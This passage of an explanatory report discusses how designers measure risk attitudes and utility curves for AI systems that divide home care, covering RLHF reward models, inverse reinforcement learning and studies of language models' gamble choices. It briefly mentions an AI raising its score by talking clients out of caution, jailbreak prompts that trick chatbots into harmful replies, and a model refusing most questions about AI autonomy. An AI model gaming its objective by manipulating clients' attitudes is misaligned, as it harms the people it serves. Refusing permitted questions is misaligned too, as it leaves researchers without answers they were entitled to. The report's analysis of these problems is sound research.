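Such reversals could affect policy. Fleurbaey and Zuber describe an education programme that would make future people less averse to risk, and that those people would have to pay for. They would have less income whatever happened, but their certainty equivalents might rise. A government that used this measure would plan the programme and then want to cancel it once it knew the outcome. Similarly, an AI system with the same objective could raise its score by talking its clients out of their caution, without providing any more care. Dietrich's proposal also has this problem when used to compare populations with different attitudes to risk. For a society of one person, it amounts to judging gambles by certainty equivalents.

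Another option is to respect people's preferences about sure outcomes but not their attitudes to risk. The system would then use one utility function for everyone who ranks sure outcomes the same way. Adding up expected riskless value does this if people's riskless value curves are the same. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider this reasonable if there is some cause to distrust people's risk attitudes, but otherwise rather disrespectful. A risk-neutral system would greatly overestimate how well off a very cautious person was when facing a gamble with a high average payoff and a serious chance of a large loss. They suggest that the shared function could reflect an average of people's attitudes, but know of no theory for deciding which attitudes society should accept.

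The last option is to let risk attitudes affect judgments about sure outcomes, as Harsanyi and Cibinel do. The result then depends on how the designer scales people's utilities. If Ann's and Bob's utilities both run from 0 at no points to 1 at 100 points, Ann has a utility of 0.73 at 50 points and Bob has only 0.27. Ann seems much better off, although their well-being is the same. Fleurbaey and Zuber prefer to scale utilities so that caution is a burden at every level. Their *Fair Utilitarianism* develops a scaling under which populations with more risk-averse people have lower welfare and a transfer from a rich person to a poor one is always an improvement. A lucky cautious person would still count as worse off than an equally lucky bold person.

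Caution may not be a burden when nothing is at risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber themselves mention the reply that cautious people may just pay more attention to threats than to opportunities when they make choices. This scaling could also give an AI system an incentive to make people bolder, because their measured welfare would rise even if nothing else changed. Using the same function for everyone removes that incentive, since changing somebody's attitude to risk would not change the score.

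### Choosing what to keep

The positions give a designer different instructions about the curve, and also about which questions to ask.

| Position | Keep | Remove | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility is well-being (Harsanyi, Broome, Greaves) | The corrected utility curve, for both risky and riskless choices | Only mistakes and process utility | How different people's utility scales correspond |
| Well-being has its own scale (Sen, Weymark) | Riskless value | Intrinsic risk attitudes, at least when dividing known amounts | Midpoint questions, and a separate question about strangers |
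| Society adopts the average attitude (Dietrich) | Riskless value, and the average attitude for risky choices | Differences between people's attitudes | Whether risks affect people together or separately |
| Attitudes set priorities (Cibinel) | Each person's own attitude, even without risk | Mistakes in measuring that attitude | Which levels of well-being count as bad and good, and how often each occurs |
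| Rank weights can be rational (Buchak) | Weights that people endorse on reflection | Weights that they withdraw | Whether respondents stand by their answers after an explanation |

Riskless value seems the best starting point for dividing known amounts of care. It doesn't give Bob lower priority than Ann because of how he feels about gambles he isn't facing, and the designer can add as much concern for equality as people's impersonal judgments support. If the system makes a risky choice for one person, it should normally follow that person's own attitude to risk.

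Building both rules into a single objective, by converting each person's gamble into a certainty equivalent and then adding up riskless values, violates statewise dominance. A designer can limit this problem by keeping the two tasks separate. The system could divide care using riskless value alone, then let each person choose between a fixed schedule and an uncertain one with the same expected value. Ann would take the fixed schedule and Bob the uncertain one, and neither choice would affect how much care the other received. This won't work for a risk that everyone has to share, such as a town's switch to an untested care provider. The designer then has to decide openly whether to follow the residents' caution or the expected total, and could put the choice to the residents themselves.

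## Scoring outcomes from comparisons and behaviour without lotteries

A designer who asks midpoint questions and lottery questions knows which curve each answer describes. Developers of AI systems more often ask people which of two outputs is better, or record what people do, and then use an algorithm to turn this data into scores. A system that maximises the average score will take some gambles and refuse others, even though nobody answered a question about gambling.

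### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. Raters compare pairs of replies, and developers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores replies and then serves as the training objective. The fit usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that raters choose A over B with probability

P(A over B) = e^s(A) / [e^s(A) + e^s(B)]

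where s is the score. Only the difference between the scores matters, and rearranging the formula gives

s(A) − s(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

Suppose a designer wants to score three home care schedules. Under A, the same carer comes every morning. Under B, a different carer comes each morning, and under C, a different carer comes at unpredictable times. Raters prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons and B to C in 88%. If the log-odds of each preference measure the difference in score, A scores ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, more than B, and B scores ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, more than C. Setting C's score to 0 gives B a score of about 2 and A a score of about 3.

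A scheduling system can now book B for certain, or request A and risk the client getting C if the regular carer is unavailable. If the chance of A is p, the request has an expected score of 3p, so the system will request A whenever p is above two thirds.

Suppose the designer then gives the same raters a standard gamble, and they demand a 90% chance of A before giving up a sure B. If C has a utility of 0 and A has a utility of 1, their answer implies a utility of 0.90 for B, but the scores give it 0.67. When the regular carer is 80% likely to be free, the system, using the scores, will take a risk on the client's behalf that the raters would refuse.

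Loss aversion and probability weighting may have inflated the 90% figure. Correcting for both, with λ at 2 and γ at 0.61 as before, lowers B's utility to about 0.66. That almost matches the scores, but only by coincidence, because the scores also depend on things unrelated to how good the schedules are.

### What the gaps measure

The gap between two scores depends on how often raters agree. Suppose some of the 12% who chose C over B had misread the descriptions, and clearer wording cuts that figure to 5%. The gap between B and C grows from 2 to 2.9, which puts B at 0.75. The system will now require a 75% chance of A instead of 67%, even though nobody has changed their mind about the schedules.

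Agreement about which reply is better can also be a poor guide to how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone will prefer the corrected reply in both cases, so Bradley–Terry treats the two improvements as equally large. Preference datasets also typically contain only one comparison of each pair of replies, too few to show how often people would choose each one.

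A different problem arises when raters compare amounts of a good, such as hours of care. Everyone who needs care will presumably prefer 100 hours to 36 and 36 hours to none. In the model, no finite gap between two scores gives a 100% probability of preferring one option, so fitting unanimous choices would push the scores apart without limit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse a version of the model that prevents this by penalising large scores. If raters compare all three pairs equally often and always agree, this version gives 36 hours a score exactly halfway between the scores for none and 100 hours.

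For 36 hours, this happens to match the home care respondent's answer to the coin-flip question. But the curve's shape depends on which amounts the designer lists. If the designer had asked about 90 hours instead of 36, the fit would have put 90 halfway. If the designer added 10 and 20 hours to the original list, 36 would move above halfway, because it would be the second best of five amounts.

### When raters disagree

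A 73% preference for A could mean that every rater is somewhat unsure, or that 73% are certain A is better and 27% are certain B is. In the second case, the gap between the scores of A and B measures the size of the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the answers but is not part of the reward model's input, including who the rater is.

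They prove that when hidden context affects the answers, the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each option wins. For example, suppose 60% of raters rank schedule A first, B second and a new schedule D third, while the other 40% rank B first, D second and A third. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against D, an average of 70%, so B scores higher even though most raters prefer A. Without D, which nobody prefers to B, A would score higher.

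Borda count also does not reflect how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 3.2 points, but 80% of raters prefer to leave it out, so the reward model scores it about 1.4 lower than the alternative.

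If the low-income students gained only 3 points, including the information would lower the average by 0.2 points, so it would be right to leave it out. But the raters would make the same choices. No method that uses only these choices can make the right decision in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version that holds even with unlimited comparisons.

The scores do rank options by average utility if hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to every option. For the gaps between scores to be right too, the variation must have the shape that Bradley–Terry assumes. Disagreement about the Pell Grant doesn't meet even the weaker condition, because income affects the value of that information much more than the value of most other information. Giving less weight to strong preferences may sometimes be useful, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues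 warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

A designer can at least look for signs of disagreement by using distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried it on data from Anthropic in which raters judged some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the model, differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two.

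They then scored each reply near the bottom of its range. With this rule, another version of the model scored the harmful reply higher on 13% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, down from 32% without it. A standard reward model did so on 25%. The designer sets how cautious the rule is by choosing how far down the range to take the score, so its caution does not represent any rater's attitude to risk.

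### Changes that leave the data the same

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains how to tell when such gaps in the data matter. It groups all the reward functions that would produce the same data. More data from the same source can never separate the functions within a group, but this does no harm if they all lead to the same decision. The table applies this idea to the three care schedules.

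| Data | Changes to the scores that leave the data the same | Position of B when C is 0 and A is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking of the schedules | Any change that keeps the order | Anywhere between 0 and 1 |
| Choice frequencies, if Bradley–Terry is correct | Adding a constant to every score | 0.67 |
| The standard gamble, if raters maximise expected utility | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number | 0.90 |

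A ranking is enough for a system that only has to pick the best available schedule, but not for one that must decide when to give up a sure B for a chance of A.

Choice frequencies also fix the unit of the scale. Doubling every score would change the predicted preference for A over B from 73% to 88%, which would no longer match the observed frequencies. But the unit reflects how consistently people answer. Suppose a designer fits one reward model to Ann's choices and another to Bob's, and adds their scores. If both care equally about their schedules but Ann answers more consistently, the gaps between her scores will be larger and the system will favour her.

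Tasks with several steps allow a further change, known as potential shaping. A designer can pay a bonus whenever the system enters a situation and take it back when the system leaves:

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current situation, s′ the next one, and Φ the bonus attached to each; γ is the discount applied to later rewards, not the probability-weighting parameter. Over a whole sequence, the bonuses cancel out except for the one attached to the starting point, so the best behaviour stays the same. Someone who sees only that behaviour therefore can't tell R from R′. A designer who treats the learned reward for a single visit as the value of that visit may be partly counting a bonus that a later step subtracts.

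### Separating goals from mistakes

Raters who compare schedules are at least trying to say which one is better. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from what people do, usually by assuming that they act optimally or make only random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer who sees only a person's actions can learn without that assumption. They describe the person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the person's goals into actions and includes any biases.

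Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer picks a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

Suppose an observer sees the home care respondent accept 40 hours for sure instead of an even chance of 100 hours or none. A concave utility curve or a misjudged coin flip could explain this choice, as either could explain the answer of 36. But the choice also fits a respondent who always picks the worst option and whose utility curve is the concave one turned upside down, so that more care is worse.

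Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last one, however implausible it is. Reversing both the reward and the planner makes an explanation hardly any longer to describe. Some absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, such as one in which the person has no goals and just happens to behave this way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally for the conjecture that a realistic account would be longer, because it would have to specify many biases and how strong each one is. Their results also depend on using a reasonable language to measure length.

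Observing the person in more situations won't necessarily help, because the absurd explanations can fit those as well. The observer has to add "normative assumptions", Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. The earlier correction for probability weighting assumed that a weight of 0.42 for a 50% chance is a mistake, a normative assumption that Buchak rejects.

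Asking people which of their choices were mistakes doesn't fully solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Still, a designer only has to consider plausible explanations that lead to different decisions, such as the concave curve and the misjudged coin flip.

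### Learning attitudes to risk from behaviour

Most inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people are risk-neutral in the reward, so the algorithm must attribute any caution to their preferences over outcomes. Starting in 2017, several researchers tried to estimate risk attitudes separately.

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea with a driving simulator. Ten people had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. For each driver, the researchers estimated the penalty attached to different outcomes and a risk measure, which turns an uncertain penalty into one number. One example is conditional value at risk, the average penalty over a set percentage of cases, counting from the worst. At 100%, this is the ordinary average, and a lower percentage means more caution.

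The model could reproduce driving styles from highly cautious to risk-neutral from about a minute of driving per person. It also predicted behaviour better than a model that assumed risk neutrality, especially when a collision was possible. But a driver may keep a long distance because of slow reactions rather than caution, so the estimates depend on an assumption about skill.

The risk measures in this study all give extra weight to bad outcomes, as rank-dependent utility can, and doubling every cost doubles the measured risk. They therefore represent caution without a curved utility function. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead fits a value function based on prospect theory.

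Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, estimate a utility curve. They assume that a person acts to maximise the expected value of

U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)

where the r's are the rewards from each of H steps. Applying U to the total allows past rewards to affect later choices. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a choice between €50 for sure and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Someone who has already earned €1,000 may gamble, while someone who has earned nothing may take the €50. Earlier models of behaviour in tasks like this could not represent such a change. When Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step task, 10 gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned. That is a small and unusual sample, but the pattern appeared even in a very simple task.

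What the observer can learn about U depends on the risks the person faces. If the result of every action is certain, U has no effect on behaviour, because anyone who prefers more reward to less will choose the action with the largest total reward.

A single risky choice only sets a bound on the utility curve. If a respondent chooses 40 hours for sure over a coin flip between 100 hours and none, u(40) must be at least 0.5, so a power curve must have an exponent below about 0.76. If they later choose the same coin flip over 30 hours for sure, the exponent must be above about 0.58. Without the power formula, the two choices would constrain the curve only at 30 and 40 hours.

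Lazzati and Metelli prove that behaviour in one environment can fit two utility curves that lead to completely different choices in another. Using the wrong curve can produce a poor imitation of the person even in the original environment. They show that an observer could identify the curve exactly by seeing all of the person's best courses of action in every possible environment of a given size. This would be like asking about every possible gamble, so in practice an observer has to choose environments that quickly narrow down the possible curves. They describe a 2023 method by Cheng and colleagues that designs new environments for this purpose, though it measures caution with conditional value at risk instead of a utility curve.

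Their method also requires the observer to know the reward function already. For home care, the meaning of U depends on which reward the observer enters. If the observer enters hours, U will be the ordinary utility curve. If the observer enters riskless value, which they would first have to find with midpoint questions or a similar method, U will be h, which shows only the intrinsic risk attitude. Lazzati and Metelli leave learning both the reward function and U from behaviour to future work.

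### Asking how much an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum try to fill the gap in comparison data by asking raters for more information. They first prove that no training method based only on comparisons can always choose the best language model. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better reply to one of them. Two developers may agree about which replies are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data will be identical, so any algorithm that uses only this data will choose the same model for both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

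Training routinely involves such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples while they trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall fit improved, but the fit got worse on 27% of the examples.

They solve this by asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. The training method then chooses scores whose differences match these amounts as closely as possible. If raters would pay £20 a week to move from care schedule C to B and another £5 to move from B to A, B's position would be 0.80, regardless of how many people had misread the descriptions.

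Whitfill and Slocum collected answers from five raters on more than 25,000 pairs of replies. The raters reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing. The researchers then compared DPO with a version trained on the amounts. In the most direct test, raters stated their overall preference between two simple models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO.

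The results for full-scale training were more modest. The model chose the preferred reply in 51.6% of cases when trained with the amounts and 51.1% without them. When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with larger stated payments, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Ordinary DPO did better on differences of style, at 66.7% against 55.6%. We would expect this pattern if the amounts direct training towards more important improvements, although the advantage is small.

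The amounts measure utility only under further assumptions. A language model's replies are partly random, so Whitfill and Slocum treat a choice between models as a choice between lotteries over replies and assume that such choices satisfy the vNM conditions. They also assume that an extra dollar always adds the same utility. Together, these assumptions rule out an intrinsic risk attitude. The raters who would pay £20 and £5 for better schedules might still demand a 90% chance of A before giving up B.

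Money also makes it harder to compare people, because a rich client may offer more than a poor one for the same improvement in care. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for differences between raters by dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. This is reasonable for representing a single developer's preferences, which is their purpose. In a system that divides care, it would hide the difference between a client who barely needs help and one who can't get out of bed without it, as scaling everyone's utility from 0 to 1 would.

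The payments were also hypothetical, so raters had little reason to think carefully about the exact sum. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work could derive such ratings from choices between lotteries. For the scheduling system, the designer could add a few comparisons between a sure B and a lottery that gives A or C, varying the chance of A, and check the scores against the answers before letting the system make risky choices about anyone's care.

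## Putting the curve into an AI's objective and testing the result

After asking these questions, a designer must turn the answers into a rule that a system can follow. The simplest rule uses one curve and adds up everyone's utilities. An example with two clients shows how this can go wrong.

### What the confound costs

Suppose both clients have the same need for home care, and the designer gives them both the respondent's curve. With a power curve of exponent a, x hours each score the same as 100 hours for one client and none for the other when

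2 × (x/100)^a = 1

The uncorrected answer to the coin-flip question gives an exponent of 0.68, so x is 36. The system would accept a total of 72 hours of care instead of 100, a loss of 28%, to make the division equal. The loss would be 12% with the correction for probability weighting and 10% with riskless value.

| Curve | Exponent | Hours each that match 100 and none | Share of the total given up | Hours for a nearby and a distant client |
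|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip answer, uncorrected | 0.68 | 36 | 28% | 62 and 31 |
| Coin-flip answer, corrected | 0.85 | 44 | 12% | 78 and 18 |
| Riskless value | 0.87 | 45 | 10% | 82 and 15 |

The last column shows a less extreme choice. If care costs the same for both clients, every concave curve leads to an equal split, so an error in the exponent does no harm. The error matters when care costs more for one client. Here the council pays for 100 hours, but one client lives so far away that carers spend a fifth of each paid hour travelling. The system divides the hours so that another paid hour would add the same utility in either home. The distant client receives 31 hours with the uncorrected curve, about twice as many as with riskless value.

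That doesn't make 15 hours the right answer. The respondent judged that giving two strangers 40 hours each was as good as giving one 100 and the other none, which means accepting a 20% smaller total for an equal division. A system that followed this judgment would provide 67 hours to the nearby client and 26 to the distant one. The uncorrected curve comes closer to that division than riskless value does, but only by luck, because misjudging a coin flip shifted the curve in the same direction as a concern about equality would.

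### An objective in three parts

To avoid depending on luck, the designer can give each influence its own place in the objective. The value curve v measures how much good x hours do one person:

v(x) = (x/100)^0.87

The priority weight g makes a gain count for more when the person has less:

g(v) = v^0.87

The system then averages the results over all n clients:

W = [g(v(x₁)) + … + g(v(xₙ))] / n

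When a plan's outcome is uncertain, the system ranks the plan by the expected value of W^c. The number c sets the system's overall attitude to risk, and lower values make it more cautious.

| Part | Question that sets it | Respondent's answer | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each person | Which amount is halfway in value between none and 100 hours? | 45 hours | Exponent of 0.87 |
| Weight on the worse off | How many hours each for two strangers are as good as 100 and none? | 40 hours | Exponent of 0.87 |
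| Attitude to risk overall | How many sure hours are as good as a coin flip between 100 and none? | 36 hours, or 44 after correction | c of 0.9, or 1.12 after correction |

The two exponents are both 0.87 by coincidence. Their product, about 0.76, is the exponent that converts hours into a score, and the answer about strangers determines it. If the midpoint had been 42 hours instead of 45, the exponents would have been 0.80 and 0.95, but the system would still have divided the hours the same way.

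The separation is useful when clients differ. Extra hours may keep their value for longer if a client can't get out of bed without help. The designer can give that client a straighter value curve without changing the priority weight. With only the combined exponent of 0.76, the designer would not know how much to straighten the curve.

Setting c at 1 makes the system neutral to risk in W. But the priority weight makes W a concave function of hours, so the system would still be cautious about risks that have nothing to do with inequality. Suppose a coin flip will give every client 100 hours or every client none. With c at 1, this is as good as 40 sure hours each, because the respondent answered 40 to the question about strangers. Setting c at 1.12 removes the extra caution and matches the corrected lottery curve, since 0.76 × 1.12 is 0.85. If the respondent understands the odds and stands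 by the answer of 36, c should be about 0.9.

| Setting of c | Sure hours each that match 100 for everyone or none for everyone | Hours each that match 100 for one client and none for the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36 | 40 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 1.12 | 44 | 40 |

The last column stays the same because c never changes the ranking of known results. In a system that adds up a single utility curve, the two columns would always match.

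The formula works less well when each client faces a separate risk. If 100 clients each have their own coin flip, about half will end up with 100 hours and half with none. The system treats this as an unequal division, equivalent to giving each client about 40 hours, although every client with the corrected curve would choose their own flip over a sure 42 hours. If clients make such choices themselves, as suggested earlier, the setting of c matters mainly for risks that everyone shares.

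### Whose attitude to risk should govern

One respondent can't set c for a whole town. The value could represent the caution of the clients, the designer or the public. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) discusses this choice as part of what she calls the moral proxy problem. If an AI system bears no moral responsibility itself, it acts on behalf of some human, but it may be unclear which one. It could act for "low-level agents", such as its users or the people whose decisions it takes over, or for "high-level agents", such as designers and regulators, who control the choices of many systems at once.

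Thoma illustrates the difference with a rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At one accident, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. All the lives count equally, so diminishing value can't justify choosing the sure rescue. Thoma nevertheless expects many people to choose it after careful thought, and considers this neither irrational nor immoral. She thinks the choice is even easier to accept if the chance of saving three is only 34%, although the gamble would still save slightly more people on average.

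Now suppose a designer has to fix the choice for 100 such emergencies, each with an independent outcome. Always choosing the sure rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the 50% chance saves 150 on average, and the probability of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Thoma concludes that the designer would be unreasonably cautious to insist on the sure rescue.

Her second example is a self-driving car that approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person, and changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 independent cases, staying would kill 300 people on average, and changing lanes would kill 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is about 0.7%.

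Human rescue coordinators rarely face such a choice more than once, so nobody previously had to choose a policy for all of them. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) distinguishes this problem from the way self-driving cars affect one another. A regulator can look for the driving style that is safest if every car adopts it, while an individual has to take the other cars' behaviour as given. But the two perspectives can lead to different choices even when no car affects any other. Thoma points out that a cautious user then has no reason of their own to accept the designer's policy, because it doesn't improve the odds in their case.

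The argument for neutrality depends on the odds and the number of gambles. With a 34% chance of saving three people each time, 100 gambles would still have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than 100 sure rescues. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 27,000 emergencies. The argument also requires the outcomes to be independent. If one software fault or one untested care provider can affect everybody at once, repeating the choice does not average out the risk.

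Suppose a home care system flips a separate coin for each of 100 clients to decide whether they get 100 hours or none, instead of giving each a guaranteed 42. The total will probably be close to 5,000 hours instead of 4,200, with only about a 4% chance of being lower, but roughly half the clients will receive nothing. Because the designer can be almost certain of this inequality, even though each client faces only a risk, the priority weight should decide whether the larger total is worth it. Under the three-part objective, it is not worth it, because each coin flip is worth only about 40 guaranteed hours.

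Thoma finds drawbacks to both approaches. If reasonable people disagree about risk, letting users choose their own settings respects their differences. Users may also see the harm firsthand and feel responsible for it. But a fleet of cautious cars would almost certainly kill more people, and designers would have to ignore this. The high-level approach avoids the extra deaths by giving companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. She doubts that users and designers can simply share responsibility, because it seems unfair to blame either group for a policy that makes sense only to the other.

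She also points out that the usual method of building AI systems includes an unstated attitude to risk. Designers write an objective that measures how well the system meets its goals, then build or train the system to maximise the expected score. This makes the system neutral to risk in the score, which is easier to defend from the high-level perspective.

### Choosing how much to defer to the user

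Clatterbuck and colleagues think the answer depends largely on what the AI is for. A "proxy agent" represents its user, as a personal assistant does, and should take the risks the user would take. An "off-the-shelf tool" only has to produce good results, so experts can set its attitude to risk or restrict the choices. Their paper lists seven arrangements, in order of increasing control by the developer. The table applies them to home care.

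| Arrangement | Possible home care system |
|---|---|
| Full deference to the user | Copies each client's caution, however extreme |
| Deference with guardrails | Copies it, but never gambles with visits the client needs to stay safe |
| Defaults that adjust partly | Starts out neutral and becomes somewhat cautious for a cautious client |
| Calibration to a group | Uses the typical caution of people like the client |
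| A menu of fixed systems | Lets the client choose a cautious, moderate or bold scheduler |
| Fixed attitudes that vary by setting | Takes fewer risks with medication visits than with cleaning |
| One fixed attitude | Uses the same caution for every client and task |

Fully deferring to even one person can be hard. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a client who wants to avoid risky investments now but also wants to avoid being poor in retirement. Safe investments satisfy the first wish but make the second harder to satisfy, so the adviser has to decide which wish to follow. The same conflict could arise in home care if a client refused any change of carer but also feared losing the service when their present carer retires.

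How much deference matters also depends on why people dislike risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious saver whose adviser gambles with their retirement savings and wins. The saver has lost nothing if caution was only a way to end up with enough money, but if they also mind someone taking such risks for them, they object to what the adviser did despite the profit. An interviewer could ask the home care respondent whether they would have a complaint if a scheduler took a similar gamble and it paid off.

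A menu lets people choose an attitude to risk without understanding a number such as c. The paper bases this idea on a table from the broker Charles Schwab, which shows hypothetical results for investments of $10,000 from 1970 to 2014. The conservative portfolio grows to about $390,000 with a largest loss of 14%, while the aggressive one grows to about $892,000 with a largest loss of 44%. A care service could describe its schedulers similarly, by the average number of hours they provide and how often clients go without a visit.

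The designer's attitude to risk should count for less than that of the clients or residents, who may go without care if a bold system's choices turn out badly. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that reckless systems can also expose developers to lawsuits and damage their reputations, which gives developers a reason to set guardrails.

### How language models choose for themselves and others

A care service could describe a client to a language model and ask it to choose a schedule, instead of using a formula. The designer would then need to know what attitude to risk the model's choices reflect.

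Mikaelson and colleagues also used their 20-token gamble to compare how nine models choose for different recipients. They told the models that the tokens were for the model itself, a human or another AI, and asked them to estimate the recipient's preferences when choosing for someone else. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that gambles when offered 9 tokens and takes the sure amount when offered 10 has a fitted certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral.

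| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

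Five of the nine models were more cautious for a human than for themselves, and the other four made no meaningful distinction between the two. Kimi K3 was the most cautious, with a certainty equivalent of 39% of the prize, close to the home care respondent's 36%. The models knew nothing about the human they were choosing for, so the results don't show how well a model would follow a client's stated attitude to risk.

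Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a model's attitude to risk from the marginal utility of the good. When Opus 5 accepts about 8 guaranteed tokens for a human, it may assume that later tokens are worth less, that people dislike risk, or both. They also used only 50% chances, so they couldn't check for probability weighting. Risk-neutral results are easier to interpret. If a model always maximises the expected number of tokens, and extra tokens are unlikely to become more valuable as they accumulate, the model probably isn't averse to risk.

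Several of these motives appear in the models' explanations. In one scenario, a pension fund for teachers can take a steady return or a gamble with equal chances of returning 12% or 2% a year. In one reply, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the steady return on the grounds that money has "sharply diminishing marginal utility". Opus 5 instead emphasised the fund's fixed obligations and its duty to people who had not agreed to the gamble. A designer would put diminishing marginal utility into the value curve and the duty into the attitude to risk. But Mikaelson and colleagues warn that these explanations may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

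GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 also became more cautious as the stakes rose. In another test, models chose between a sure amount and a gamble with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times its average. As the average rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's risk premium rose from zero to about 8% of the average, and Opus 5's rose from about 5% to 15%. A power curve can't represent this pattern, because it implies the same percentage at every scale. A designer who fitted a power curve to small gambles would therefore underestimate how cautious these models are about large ones.

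### Stable answers and refusals

A measured attitude to risk is of little use if it changes with the wording of the question. Mikaelson and colleagues asked four leading models the same question repeatedly and in many different forms. They describe Opus 5 as "substantially more stable than the other models", but by their accompanying figures it was the least stable of the four. They define stability by how little the answers vary, and one caption states that lower values mean more stable behaviour. When the same question was repeated, the spread of Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 0.312 tokens, compared with no more than 0.034 for the others. Its certainty equivalent also changed by 1.459 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were presented together or separately, while those of the other models did not change.

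Stable answers don't prove that a model has a suitable attitude to risk, though. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models answer consistently because they calculate the expected amount for each option and choose the larger. Older models usually made the same calculation, but more often chose the other option because of details of the situation. Among replies that chose the option with the higher average, the share that never discussed the situation rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A model that only compares averages would answer consistently about home care and still ignore what happens to a client who receives none.

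The opposite problem is that a model may refuse to choose. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. On a question about how much autonomy an AI should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. A care service that discarded refusals would misjudge how the model behaves.

### Whether language models maximise expected utility

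In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied language models' preferences across many kinds of outcomes, rather than their attitude to one gamble. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. For each model, they then fitted a utility to each outcome from how often the model chose it. More capable models chose more consistently, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

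The researchers also fitted a utility to each lottery and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The difference shrank as models became more capable, including when they had to work out the probabilities themselves, for example of an election result. Scores from comparisons therefore seem to be a better guide to choices between lotteries for more capable models.

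Even a perfect test result would not show why a model's curve bends, so a designer would still need to ask questions about choices that involve no risk before using the curve to divide care.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities for different quantities of a good often closely followed a logarithmic curve. If a model had such a curve for money and maximised expected utility, it would value an even chance of $5 or $15 at $8.66, about 13% below the average, and this percentage discount would be the same at any scale. In the test by Mikaelson and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such caution at $10, and its discount was less than 13% even at $10 million. The two papers covered different models and goods, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But the difference means that a designer should not assume a curve fitted to a model's comparisons will predict its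 choices about gambles.

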